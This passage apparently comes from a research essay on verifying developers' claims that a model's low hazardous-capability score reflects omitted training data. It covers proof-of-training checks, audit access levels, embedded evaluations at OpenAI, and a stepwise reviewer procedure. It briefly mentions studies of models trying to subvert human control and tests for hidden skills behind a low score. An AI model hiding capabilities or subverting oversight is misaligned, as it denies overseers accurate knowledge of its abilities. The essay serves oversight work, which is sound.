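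On GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, these checks caught transcripts stitched together from two training runs and checkpoints the researchers had made up. They could also show that a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to use. Without retraining, the new tests used about 1.3% of the original compute.

A developer with a low virology score has a different reason to lie, because it would want to conceal data it *did* use. The memory test can't help there, since the verifier doesn't have the hidden documents, but retraining can. Choi and colleagues detected additions of 5% and 50% to a single segment. But if the invented developer spread its undeclared 8.6 billion tokens evenly over the whole run, they would add only 0.04% to each segment. Nobody has shown that retraining could distinguish an addition that small from the small random differences between any two runs on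 real hardware. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol misses small additions. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training.

Later work has mostly tried to keep the data private. *ZKPROV* (2025) cryptographically links a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of fine-tuning to the origin of the data. But a reviewer also needs evidence that the developer used no other data, which a link to an approved dataset doesn't provide by itself. Proving every step would provide it, but Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

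For reinforcement learning, the reviewer can compare the compute in the logs with the company's total and ask about any shortfall. This could expose a large hidden run, but a run the size of Wu's science training, at 523 GPU-hours, would be too small to notice in a large company's total.

### What access reviewers have had

In practice, few outsiders have been able to use any of the stronger methods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators could only query models as ordinary users do. They propose four levels of audit:

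- At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and rely on the company's statements about how it was trained. They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- At level 2, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors also see samples of training logs, compute records and part of the training data.
- At level 3, they get all the training data and cryptographic evidence such as "proof of training".
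- At level 4, they add measures such as hardware checks and surprise inspections to catch deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. A level 1 audit can't test premise 4, because the auditor takes the developer's word for it. A level 2 audit could test it in part, but the auditor would still have to assume that the samples are representative and that the developer isn't hiding anything.

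Several reviews have covered either the right subjects or the right kind of records, but not both. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* mentions outside assessments that measured what GPT-5 could do in wet-lab planning and offensive security. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about capabilities and monitoring. They also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

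The deepest access so far came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them. METR's access includes the model's attempts at tasks during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (RL) run. A reviewer would need the same records to check an inventory of RL environments, but METR is using them to look for misaligned behaviour.

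Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six spent four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control. Early in December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Apollo's head of research said the company had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI disputes (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

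Publication is also a point of disagreement. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Those terms would suit a review of training data, because the reviewer could publish its conclusions while keeping the evidence secret. Other reviewers may have less freedom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that both companies sought control over what auditors publish.

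Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. But no published review seems to have checked a claim that a model's training explains its low hazard score. The closest case is OpenAI's own comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which METR reviewed the fine-tuning method but not the records of the biology data.

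### A procedure for a reviewer

A reviewer could work through the following steps in order, going as far as their access allows.

1. Ask the developer to state in numbers what it left out, at which stages, and how large a shortfall it expects. If it won't, the low score remains unexplained.
2. Measure the gap again with private general and hazard tests. If it disappears, there is nothing for the training to explain.
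3. Test a helpful-only version and a briefly trained one. If the score jumps, the model probably had the skill all along, and the reviewer should reject the explanation. If it stays low, the skill may be missing.
4. Compare the old and new models on matched questions, and check any broad claim about code against the tokenizer and the model's output. These tests can contradict the developer's account, but agreement only makes it plausible.
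5. Measure the base model's prediction error by subject. A shortfall confined to the hazardous subject suggests that the gap opened in pretraining. If there is none, the developer needs to explain the low score by what happened in post-training.
6. Sample the corpus and the RL tasks, and compare the logged compute with the company's total. If everything matches, the reviewer can conclude that the records support the account, provided that they are complete.
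7. Retrain randomly chosen segments of pretraining and run the memory tests. If they pass, the reviewer can conclude that the declared data produced the base model, apart from small additions. Any claim about reinforcement learning still depends on the logs.
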